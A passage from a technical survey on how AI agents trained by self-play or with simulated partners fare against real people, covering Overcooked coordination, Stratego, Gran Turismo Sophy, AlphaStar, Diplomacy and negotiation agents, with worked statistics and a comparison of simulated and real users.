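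*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports enough figures on six methods to check this. The cross-play scores in the table are averages over the five kitchens. GAMMA trains a model to generate new partners.

| Training method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State Blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
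| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 108 | 2.1 |

State Blocking ranks first in both columns, but the order below it is very different. Fictitious Co-Play is second in cross-play but tied for fourth when paired with people, while E3T rises from fifth to second. Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen with the highest scores, has a large effect on the cross-play averages. Leaving it out moves self-play to last place, but Fictitious Co-Play stays second and E3T fifth.

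Jha and colleagues had a similar result in 2025, when their agent beat E3T in cross-play but scored lower with people. Training with a partner that makes random moves may have prepared E3T for people's hesitations and slips. Fully trained agents make few such mistakes, so being able to cope with them doesn't raise an agent's cross-play score.

Cross-play also tests each method with different partners. A Fictitious Co-Play agent is paired with other Fictitious Co-Play agents, which have learned to adjust to almost anyone, so its score partly reflects how well those partners adjust to it. *ZSC-Eval* tested its five methods with the same set of partners, which may be why its ranking came much closer to the ranking from tests with people.

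Tests with human proxies can also mislead. When paired with clones of human players, the Hidden-Utility agent beat its rivals in Asymmetric Advantages and matched the best of them in the Coordination Ring and the Counter Circuit. With real people, it had no advantage in Asymmetric Advantages but a significant one in the Counter Circuit. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* attributes the small differences between agents in the clone tests to the clones' limited ability to imitate the variety of human behaviour.

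### Which gains recur

Training with some kind of variety regularly beats plain self-play. Self-play agents ranked last when tested with people in the 2021 study by Strouse and colleagues, and again five years later in the State Blocking study, which used different software and participants.

The most consistent improvement is that agents get in people's way less. The Fictitious Co-Play agent kept moving more than its rivals in four of five kitchens. In the Coordination Ring, the Hidden-Utility agent was the only one that made way for the other player. Agents trained in changing kitchens had the fewest collisions in their study, as did the State Blocking agent in its own. Participants rated CECP as the least obstructive. These methods vary very different things, so the benefit probably comes from practising in many more situations, whatever the source of the variety.

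There is much less evidence for ranking the newer methods. Fictitious Co-Play won in 2021, then lost to the new method in each of the four later studies. The new method's developers ran each of these studies, and developers know their own method best and decide how much training and tuning the others get. CECP's study with people also left out E3T and the Hidden-Utility and State Blocking agents. E3T had outscored the changing-kitchens method on which CECP builds, so CECP's win over that earlier method doesn't show that it would beat E3T.

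### How far one cooking game can carry the conclusion

All five human studies used Overcooked, and the two on changing kitchens used only the Coordination Ring and the Counter Circuit. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* counts more than 700 papers that have used the game to study cooperation with new partners. In the standard version, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither needs to tell the other anything. The games are short, and everyone knows what counts as success.

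More varied training suits Overcooked because it deals with the unfamiliar situations that cause much of the trouble there. It was much less reliable in the kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built, where one cook has to signal the recipe to the other.

The population also has to grow quickly as the number of conventions in a task increases. Ten independent choices between two equally good habits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 32 training runs can cover at most 32 of them. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

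The State Blocking team tested this problem in a small game. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each go to a different one of four goals, so there are 24 ways to share out the goals. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own training partners and 236 with strangers. Their training population came from ten runs, so if each run settled on one way of sharing the goals, the population covered at most ten of the 24. State Blocking agents scored 982 with their own training partners and 957 with strangers, which suggests that a method can cover many conventions without training a separate partner for each. No people took part in this test, and human players might bring other conventions, such as always taking the nearest goal or waiting to see where the others go.

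## Matches against expert human opponents

Developers who train an agent to compete with people often finish by matching it against a few of the best human players. This measures how well the agent plays against those experts over a handful of games. The experts have good reason to look for weaknesses, but finding them takes practice against the agent, and most matches end before the experts have had much.

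### Ataraxos and the Stratego champion

In Stratego, a two-player board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The match took place in July 2025 and the paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026).

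Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, without any human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training shifts both towards choices that led to wins, while also pulling them towards random play. Without that pull, learning in games with hidden information tends to cycle, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Both the shifts and the pull start out strong and weaken during training. When the researchers relaxed the pull too quickly, the agent became predictable and often easy to exploit.

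In self-play, the computer knows what both sides' hidden pieces are. The team could therefore train a third network, the belief network, to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player can see. Ataraxos then chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network draws many possible versions of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each move it is considering, the program plays on from these versions for up to 40 turns, using its own move network for both sides.
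3. It averages the network's estimates of who is winning at the end, and gives more probability to the moves with the best averages.
4. It picks a move at random according to these probabilities.

The belief network was trained only on games between copies of Ataraxos, so its predictions about human opponents are based on how Ataraxos arranges and moves its pieces. These predictions are partly wrong. Human players noticed, for example, that Ataraxos puts its flag in a back corner more often than people do.

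A penalty keeps the new move probabilities close to those of the move network, which limits how much a wrong guess can mislead the program. In tests against an automated opponent, Ataraxos was rated 2,218 Elo points with the search and 2,095 without it. (A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games.) When the researchers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the version that doesn't search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then relies on quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

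The agent scored 2,218 points with the belief network's guesses and 2,148 with guesses that assume an opponent who plays at random. The margins of error overlap, so the agent doesn't seem to depend heavily on guessing the hidden pieces well.

Niemeijer had a better chance to study his opponent than most experts get. He played the games over three weeks and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could safely reuse anything that worked. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for the program. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

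Self-play should carry over best to people in two-player zero-sum games such as Stratego. Nobody has proved that Ataraxos is close to a minimax policy, but a champion tested it seriously by spending three weeks looking for a way to beat it.

The team used the same techniques to train agents for Hanabi, and two copies playing together averaged 24.65 out of 25 points. Those games involved no people, and earlier Hanabi agents with similar scores did much worse with human partners.

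### An earlier Stratego program and its opponents

DeepMind tested its Stratego program, DeepNash, on a gaming website in April 2022, where it won 42 of the 50 games counted. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had already left that site. The opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

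At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer. Its 84% success rate against whoever was online was therefore weak evidence of how it would do against the best players. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival program, but they had offered to arrange a match between the two programs. DeepMind replied that the DeepNash code no longer worked.

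### Racing drivers who brake early

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent developed at Sony in 2022, learned to drive in a realistic PlayStation game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that practising against copies of itself was not enough. People sometimes brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has only followed its own copies hasn't learned to allow for this and runs into the back of the car in front.

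In racing, a driver can be penalised because the driver ahead made a mistake, whereas in a zero-sum game such as chess, an opponent's mistake doesn't hurt a player. The team therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers.

The training needed the right mixture of opponents. A version trained against only the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The researchers measured this in simulated races between teams of four cars, counting both points and questionable collisions.

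Even a good mixture of opponents may never create some important situations. For example, a driver can overtake on a long straight by following closely behind another car, where there is less air resistance, and then swinging out. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on the left. With help from a retired competitive driver, the team identified such situations on each track and made the agent practise variations of them. In the overtaking exercises, simple scripted drivers followed set lines, including ones on the left. These drivers were useful because the learned opponents rarely drove there.

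### How etiquette entered the reward

In official races, human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision. The rules are ambiguous and the stewards consider the context, so the team couldn't copy the rules into the reward. It tried several formulas for assigning blame, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

The final reward instead subtracted points for every collision, whoever caused it. Hitting a car from behind brought an extra penalty proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so the extra penalty was four times as large at a difference of 20 km/h as at 10 km/h. On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so the team added a separate penalty there for collisions that were probably the agent's fault.

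Four Sophy cars raced four of the best Japanese players on three tracks on 2 July 2021. The human team won by 86 points to 70. Sophy won a rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52, close to the maximum of 116 that a team could score. Between the two events, the researchers had changed Sophy's training opponents, training programme, reward and network size, so the rematch can't show how much the new opponents helped. The simulated races are better evidence for that, because the researchers could change the opponents alone.

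The start at Sarthe remained a problem. Eight Sophy cars could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but races with people always involved a lot of bumping. After trying many rewards, the team used a gentler policy for the first 2,100 metres and then a more competitive one. Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in the Sarthe race, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

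Sophy had no human opponents in training, but people helped choose the version that raced in October. Test drivers raced against the last few candidates, and their opinions counted in the final decision.

### AlphaStar and opponents that look for weaknesses

In the war game StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three sides, build armies at the same time and see only part of what the other is doing. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 in December 2018, though he wasn't playing his usual side. A week later, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 while he played the side he specialises in, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

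A different trained agent played each of these games, so the players couldn't use what they had learned about one agent in the next game. TLO later defended MaNa's play by pointing out how hard it is to face an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience of it (Fortune, 2019).

In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar. Jeffrey, in *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II*, writes that MaNa found a weakness in the agent's reliance on a large army of one type of unit. He scouted the army and built units that were effective against it. This version also had a restricted view of the map, more like a person's, so a single game can't show how much of the loss was due to its strategy.

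DeepMind's later version put more effort into finding such weaknesses during training. An agent that only plays itself can forget how to beat strategies it has stopped using, and DeepMind found that having the agent play all its earlier versions was not enough either. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the solution to practising with a friend who is trying to expose your flaws.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents are trained to beat every agent in the league, main exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters to find strategies that no agent in the league can beat. The program regularly saves frozen copies of all three kinds as opponents, and it had almost 900 after 44 days.

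The main agents spend about half of their games on saved opponents, with a preference for those they often lose to. If w is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − w)^p,

where p controls how strong the preference is. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This keeps a rare but effective counter-strategy from getting lost among hundreds of easy opponents.

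In a simplified test against programs, with one map and one side, main agents trained without exploiters were rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. If the usual Elo formula holds, main agents trained with both kinds of exploiter would win about 84% of games against those trained with neither.

AlphaStar also depended on human data. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games, and a penalty kept it from drifting too far from human play during the league. Without human data, its rating in the simplified test was 149, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0. Human games supplied strategies that an agent learning only by trial and error might never discover. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well on the ground will at first do worse when it tries aircraft, so it may never find a good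 strategy that uses them.

The finished agents played 30 games as each race on StarCraft's official server, under anonymous accounts. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players. An earlier round of tests ended early because the agent's anonymity was compromised after 50 games.

Vinyals and colleagues state that this test doesn't directly measure how well the agent would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and exploit it. MaNa praised the new version but said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Training against exploiters had made AlphaStar more robust against other programs, but the anonymous games gave people no chance to find the weaknesses those exploiters had missed.

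### A dogfight with the simulator's rules

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16 fighter jets using only guns. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the same simulator.

The agent often flew almost straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed in. US Air Force training rules prohibit such head-on gun attacks because they risk a collision, so pilots don't practise them. In the simulator, a near miss endangered nobody. The agent also received the other aircraft's exact position and speed, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors. This made it easier for the agent to aim in the short time available.

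DARPA's follow-up programme put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 they flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents had to follow safety rules for training flights, and pilots on board could take over at any time. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights showed that such agents can manoeuvre near a crewed aircraft under those safety rules. DARPA didn't publish who won the dogfights, so it is unclear whether the agents' advantage in the simulator carried over to real flight.

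### What a few games can show

Suppose that Ataraxos has the same chance p of winning every decisive game against Niemeijer, and that no game affects another. It won 15 of 16 decisive games. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time:

16p¹⁵(1 − p) + p¹⁶ = 0.025.

This gives a lower end of about 0.70. The same calculation for results at least as bad gives an upper end of 0.998. The match leaves little doubt that Ataraxos was the stronger player, but it doesn't show precisely how much stronger.

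Here are the intervals for several matches, leaving out draws. Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player.

| Match | Wins–losses | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos v. Niemeijer, Stratego | 15–1 | 94% | 70–99.8% |
| Ataraxos v. championship visitors | 38–2 | 95% | 83–99% |
| DeepNash v. players at the 2023 championship | 19–9 | 68% | 48–84% |
| Ataraxos without search v. Niemeijer, Barrage | 26–21 | 55% | 40–70% |
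| Ataraxos with search v. Niemeijer, Barrage | 31–14 | 69% | 53–82% |
| AlphaStar v. MaNa, December 2018 | 5–0 | 100% | 48–100% |

A 5–0 win is still barely compatible with an agent that would lose slightly more than half its games. The same applies to the AlphaDogfight result. Sophy won all three races in the October rematch, which it would do one time in eight against an equal team, so its large lead in points is better evidence than its number of wins.

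The games in all these matches are probably not independent, because people learn from one game to the next. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge this for Niemeijer. If his chances improved during the match, the average over 20 games would overstate how well Ataraxos was doing against him by the end. An interval also applies only to the player who took part, and another expert's style might suit the agent less.

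The two Barrage series give some evidence about the effect of practice. Niemeijer first played 50 games against the version without search, then 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way and had a similar style. He won fewer games in the second series despite this experience. The difference between 55% and 69% could be luck, since its standard error is about 10 percentage points, but he evidently hadn't found a trick that he could use repeatedly.

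A short match can easily miss a weakness in the agent. If a player would stumble on it in 5% of games, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it never comes up in 20 games. Once someone has found it, they can exploit it in every game against a fixed agent, as people did with a weakness in superhuman Go programs. Looking for such a weakness takes many more games, or a program trained to find it, whose play people can then try to copy.

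## Bargaining and alliances with people

Someone who is bargaining can walk away, whereas an expert opponent in a game like Stratego can only try to win. Some people walk away even when doing so loses them points. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered this in *Deal or No Deal?*, when they trained agents to bargain with people in written English.

In their game, two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the entries differ, or the players give up, both get 0.

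Researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people, about 80% of which ended in a deal, and trained a model to imitate them. This model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then trained a second agent by reinforcement learning, with the imitation model as its partner. They kept the partner fixed because, when both models learned, the messages drifted away from human language.

They also tried planning. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates and simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, writing both sides itself. It then sends the candidate with the best average result.

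These are the average scores, counting failed negotiations as 0:

| Agent | Score with the imitation model | Deals reached | Score with people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements scored highest against the imitation model, but against people it scored slightly less than plain imitation. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points with people and 8.8 with the model. If it had also reached deals with people 94.4% of the time, as it did with the model, it would have averaged about 7.6 points overall. So failed negotiations accounted for roughly 3.0 points of the 3.7-point drop in its average score. People also scored less with this agent, averaging 4.2 points, compared with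 5.8 with the imitation model.

The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the model than on people. They also sometimes opened a message with "deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed their partners. Lewis and colleagues report that people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent. Participants had been told they were bargaining with another person, and few seemed to realise they weren't.

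The pay terms may have made it easier for people to leave without a deal. For the recorded conversations, participants got 15 cents each, plus 5 cents for the maximum score. If the same terms applied in the test with agents, a person who turned down a 5-point deal lost points but no money.

### Why holding out pays in training

Suppose the agent's training partner offers it a deal worth 5 points and always raises the offer to 8 after five refusals. The agent's best response is then to refuse five times, so it learns to do that.

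Now suppose a person would also offer 8 after five refusals, but has a 15% chance of leaving at each round. The chance that the person is still there at the end is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. On average, holding out is worth

0.85⁵ × 8 ≈ 3.5 points,

so the agent would do better to accept the 5.

Holding out stops being worthwhile once the partner's chance of leaving exceeds about 9% per round. An agent trained with a simulated partner that has a 5% chance of leaving each round would still learn to hold out, for an expected 6.2 points. At 10%, holding out would be worth only 4.7 points, so the agent would learn to accept.

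The imitation model's training data included failed negotiations, since a fifth of the human conversations ended without a deal. But people presumably seldom made the same demand five times in a row, so the data contained few examples of how people respond to such repetition.

### Self-play that helped with people

Seven years later, self-play in the same game gave a much better result. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5, a general language model, without any examples of human bargaining:

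1. The model plays 500 games with a copy of itself, following written instructions.
2. The program keeps each player's side of a conversation if that player scored above average.
3. The model trains further on the conversations that the program kept.
4. The process repeats up to ten times.

The researchers also varied how far the players' interests overlap by making each player's reward its own points plus w times the other player's points. With w = 0, this is the original game. With w = 1, both players want the highest combined points, and with w = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

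The team tested agents from different stages of training in 1,175 conversations with people:

| Game | With a copy: before / after | With people: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Original (w = 0) | 0.4 / 5.8 | 0.8 / 4.9 |
| Shared points (w = 1) | 0.7 / 12.1 | 4.6 / 11.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with a copy of itself in 6.8% of games. It invented items, misstated its own values and entered deals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. In the original game, training raised the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal from 13.3% to 76.5%.

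However, the agent didn't become a better bargainer. In the games with people that ended in a deal, its score had almost no correlation with the number of training rounds (−0.04). After training, only 49% of all games with people ended in a deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. After self-play, GPT-3.5 reached deals with people as often as the 2017 imitation model had and scored about the same (4.9 points versus 4.7). This was the level from which Lewis and colleagues started their reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and paid them differently.

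Liao and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human conversations from 2017. With this training alone, the model scored 4.8 points with people, about as much as with self-play from scratch. Two further rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. So self-play may have added something beyond the basic rules, but most of the benefit came from the initial training on human conversations.

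Several other differences may have helped. The 2017 training partner conceded just as readily however aggressively the agent bargained. In self-play, an agent that learns to refuse everything soon faces a copy that also refuses everything. Both then score 0, and the program discards the conversation. Liao and colleagues observed that long arguments often ended without a deal, and that conversations in the original game became shorter during training.

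Participants in the original game also had more reason to stay, because they earned 20 cents per point. The researchers had found in their own work that paying a bonus only for a perfect score encouraged people to finish games as quickly as possible.

Liao and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Ten rounds may be too few for the agent to adapt too closely to itself, although ten rounds is still up to 5,000 games, more than the 4,086 simulated conversations used in 2017. A language model has learned from the writing of many people, so playing with a copy of itself may be more like playing with a varied population. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

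### Where the same method stopped working

In the shared-points game, the agent seems to have adapted too closely to itself. Its score with people peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. After ten rounds, the agent reached a deal in 91% of games with its copy but only 64% with people. Perfect players would average about 15 points, so a 64% agreement rate implies an average below 10 unless the games that ended in a deal happened to have unusually valuable items. Some negotiations failed because people didn't read the agent's very long messages to the end.

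With w = −1, the agents learned a convention that worked only with copies of themselves. Each player was supposed to enter the items it would receive, but the agents learned to enter the items the other player should receive. When both copies did this, their entries still added up to the whole pool and the deal counted. If one player was a person who followed the instructions, the entries usually didn't add up to the pool. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without a deal.

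In this version of the game, an agent that never reaches a deal meets the minimax guarantee, although it is useless as a negotiator. A player can guarantee at least 0 by claiming every item, so the value of the game is 0, which is also what both sides get without a deal. Self-play can therefore fail to produce a useful negotiator here, even though it should carry over best to people when one side's gain is the other's loss.

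### Alliances between players who can't talk

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended province usually requires support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains the game is designed so that nobody can win without help. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

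If the game ends in a draw, researchers often divide the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would get 61%, 24% and 15% of the points. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after correcting for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

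For the seven-player game, the team tested DORA with other programs, not people. DipNet, by Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also learned from human games and looks ahead before it moves. In each test, one agent played with six copies of another:

| Single player | Six others | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
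| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Agents with human habits scored almost nothing when they played among copies of DORA. When DORA played alone among copies of another agent, it scored below average with SearchBot and above average with the weaker DipNet. So DORA could win some games by skill, but much of its strength depended on playing with agents like itself.

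The results between training runs suggest a clash of conventions. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on which province to attack and whose unit moves in while the other supports it, because a support order only works if it exactly matches the attack. Either arrangement is fine if both players follow it, but a player who supports an attack on one province while the ally attacks another wastes the turn. Two runs of DORA apparently settled such choices differently, although they used the same method.

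The same team also started self-play from networks trained on human games. That agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, far above DORA's 11.0%, but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. The best version kept the human-trained network that suggested moves fixed throughout self-play and stopped training early. Both choices limited how far the agent could move away from human play.

### Keeping the agent close to human play

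Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, turned this into an explicit rule, called piKL. The agent starts with a model that predicts how likely people are to choose each action. It then looks for action probabilities that maximise

expected value − λ · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the human model's, and λ sets the price of moving away. The solution is that an action's probability is proportional to

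(its probability in the human model) × exp(value/λ).

Suppose people choose a familiar action 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and the familiar action has a value of 0 and the better one a value of 1. With λ = 1, the better action has a weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and the familiar one has a weight of 0.8, so the better action's probability is 0.54/1.34, or 0.40. With λ = 0.2, the better action's weight is 0.2 × e⁵ ≈ 29.7 and its probability is 0.97.

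If people chose the better action once in a thousand times, its probability with λ = 0.2 would be just 0.13. The rule thus allows clear improvements on common human moves but makes the agent unlikely to choose actions that people rarely take. If the human model gives an action zero probability, the agent never chooses it, whatever its value.

The value of an action in Diplomacy depends on what the other players do, so the program applies the same rule to all seven players. It repeatedly updates the probabilities of each player's actions in response to what the others have chosen so far. The simulated players therefore have human habits but also look after their own interests. This method predicted human moves at least as well as plain imitation did, and it played much better.

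*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, trained with an extended version of this method. Instead of using one fixed λ, the program draws a value for each player from a range. A player with a high λ mostly follows common habits, while one with a low λ deviates whenever it would gain by doing so. The agent plans for the whole range but uses a low λ for its own moves, because playing like people is not necessarily the best response to them.

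*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) takes a similar approach. It first uses a range of λ values to model people of different skill levels, then trains an agent to respond well to those models while staying close to the human clone.

Two versions of Diplodocus and other programs played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and all players were anonymous during the game. The Diplodocus versions had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third in a rating model.

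This is much better evidence about people than DORA's seven-player results, because each agent had to find allies among six human players. But as in AlphaStar's anonymous games, players couldn't study the program's habits from one game to the next, and they couldn't deliberately gang up on it either.

Keeping the 2017 negotiating agents close to human records also wouldn't necessarily have made them less stubborn. Lewis and colleagues regularly retrained their agent on human conversations during reinforcement learning, and its training partner was a model of people. Making that partner self-interested might not have helped either, because a player who only wants points accepts a poor deal rather than nothing. The partner would have had to be based on evidence of how people respond to someone who refuses to compromise.

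### A recent negotiator that bargained only with models

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (October 2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues address the problem of giving credit to the messages that helped, as STAGPO did for customer-service agents. Their method, PaCPO, runs each scenario in two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether a colleague can attend a meeting, and no plan is right in both.

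After each message, the program prompts the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and checks the answer in both versions. An agent that hasn't yet found out whether the colleague can attend will give the same plan in both and be wrong in at least one. PaCPO moves part of the final reward to the messages after which the agent gives the right plan for each version. In the paper's example, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for three messages become 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, which still add up to 1.

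The team trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, with a fixed copy of the original model as its partner. On everyday tasks such as splitting a bill or booking a shared room, training with PaCPO raised the success rate from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 25.0% for PPO, a standard method. When each trained agent instead dealt with a copy of itself, PaCPO averaged 28.3% and PPO 27.2%, so PaCPO's lead shrank from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

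For negotiation, the researchers trained agents separately on CaSiNo, a game in which two campers divide three units each of food, water and firewood. Each camper has a private ranking of the three items and gets 5 points per unit of the first choice, 4 of the second and 3 of the third. Because the agents trained on this game, the results show how well the method works with direct training, but not whether skills from the everyday tasks carry over to bargaining.

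Besides counting deals, the team measured how good they were for both sides. It subtracted the 5 points that a camper gets without a deal from each camper's score, multiplied the two gains, and divided by the highest possible product. Suppose one camper ranks food first, the other ranks firewood first, and both rank water second. If the first takes all the food and two units of water, and the second takes the rest, they get 23 and 19 points. The product is 18 × 14 = 252, which is the maximum. If they split every item two to one and end up with 17 and 21 points, the product is 12 × 16 = 192, or 76% of the maximum.

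| Training | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Joint gain, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 27.4% |
| GRPO | 53.5% | 42.1% |
| PPO | 60.5% | 45.9% |
| PaCPO | 64.0% | 49.4% |

Training clearly helped, but there were only 86 test negotiations, so PaCPO's lead over PPO comes down to three extra deals.

No people negotiated with these agents. Two experts read 48 conversations from the everyday tasks and judged the outcomes, which checks the scoring but not how a person would have responded. In the 2017 experiment, the agent that reached the most deals with a model reached the fewest with people, so the higher agreement rates in CaSiNo are weak evidence that people would accept more of these agents' offers.

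## Simulated users compared with real ones

Researchers can measure how much simulated users differ from people by testing both with the same agent on the same tasks. They then compare how the users behave, how often the agent succeeds, and how each kind of user rates the agent.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench tasks described earlier. They recruited 451 people in the United States for its 165 airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Each participant read what a customer wanted, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played that customer in a chat window. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare people with one another. They gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, of which 27 were general language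 models playing a customer and four were models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human.

### Four differences in behaviour

| Kind of behaviour | Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Giving information | Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
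| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

UserLM-8b is a model fine-tuned on WildChat to simulate users. It errs in the opposite direction from GPT-4o on uncertainty, so simulated users don't all share one bias.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The human participant typed only the name and postcode when asked for them, and needed eight turns.

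The figures on reactions to errors are the least reliable. They come from word lists that the researchers applied to every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A customer who asks for a red suitcase "instead" therefore counts as changing approach.

### How the User-Sim Index works

For each feature, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulated users' figure M with the human figure H using the Dice score:

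100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

The Dice score is 100 if the simulator's average for a feature equals the average for real users. GPT-4o scores 6.7 for short turns (2 × 1.0 / 30.0) and 47.6 for politeness. Averaging the feature scores gives one score for each of the four kinds of behaviour. Because the score only compares averages, a simulator can score 100 for politeness by being polite in 15.3% of turns in every conversation, the average for real users, even if some people are polite all the time and many never are.

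The fifth component is calibration error, which compares the agent's success with simulated users and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, based on the agent's average success across all the simulators. The error is

Σ (share of tasks in the band) × |success with simulated users − success with people|, summed over the bands.

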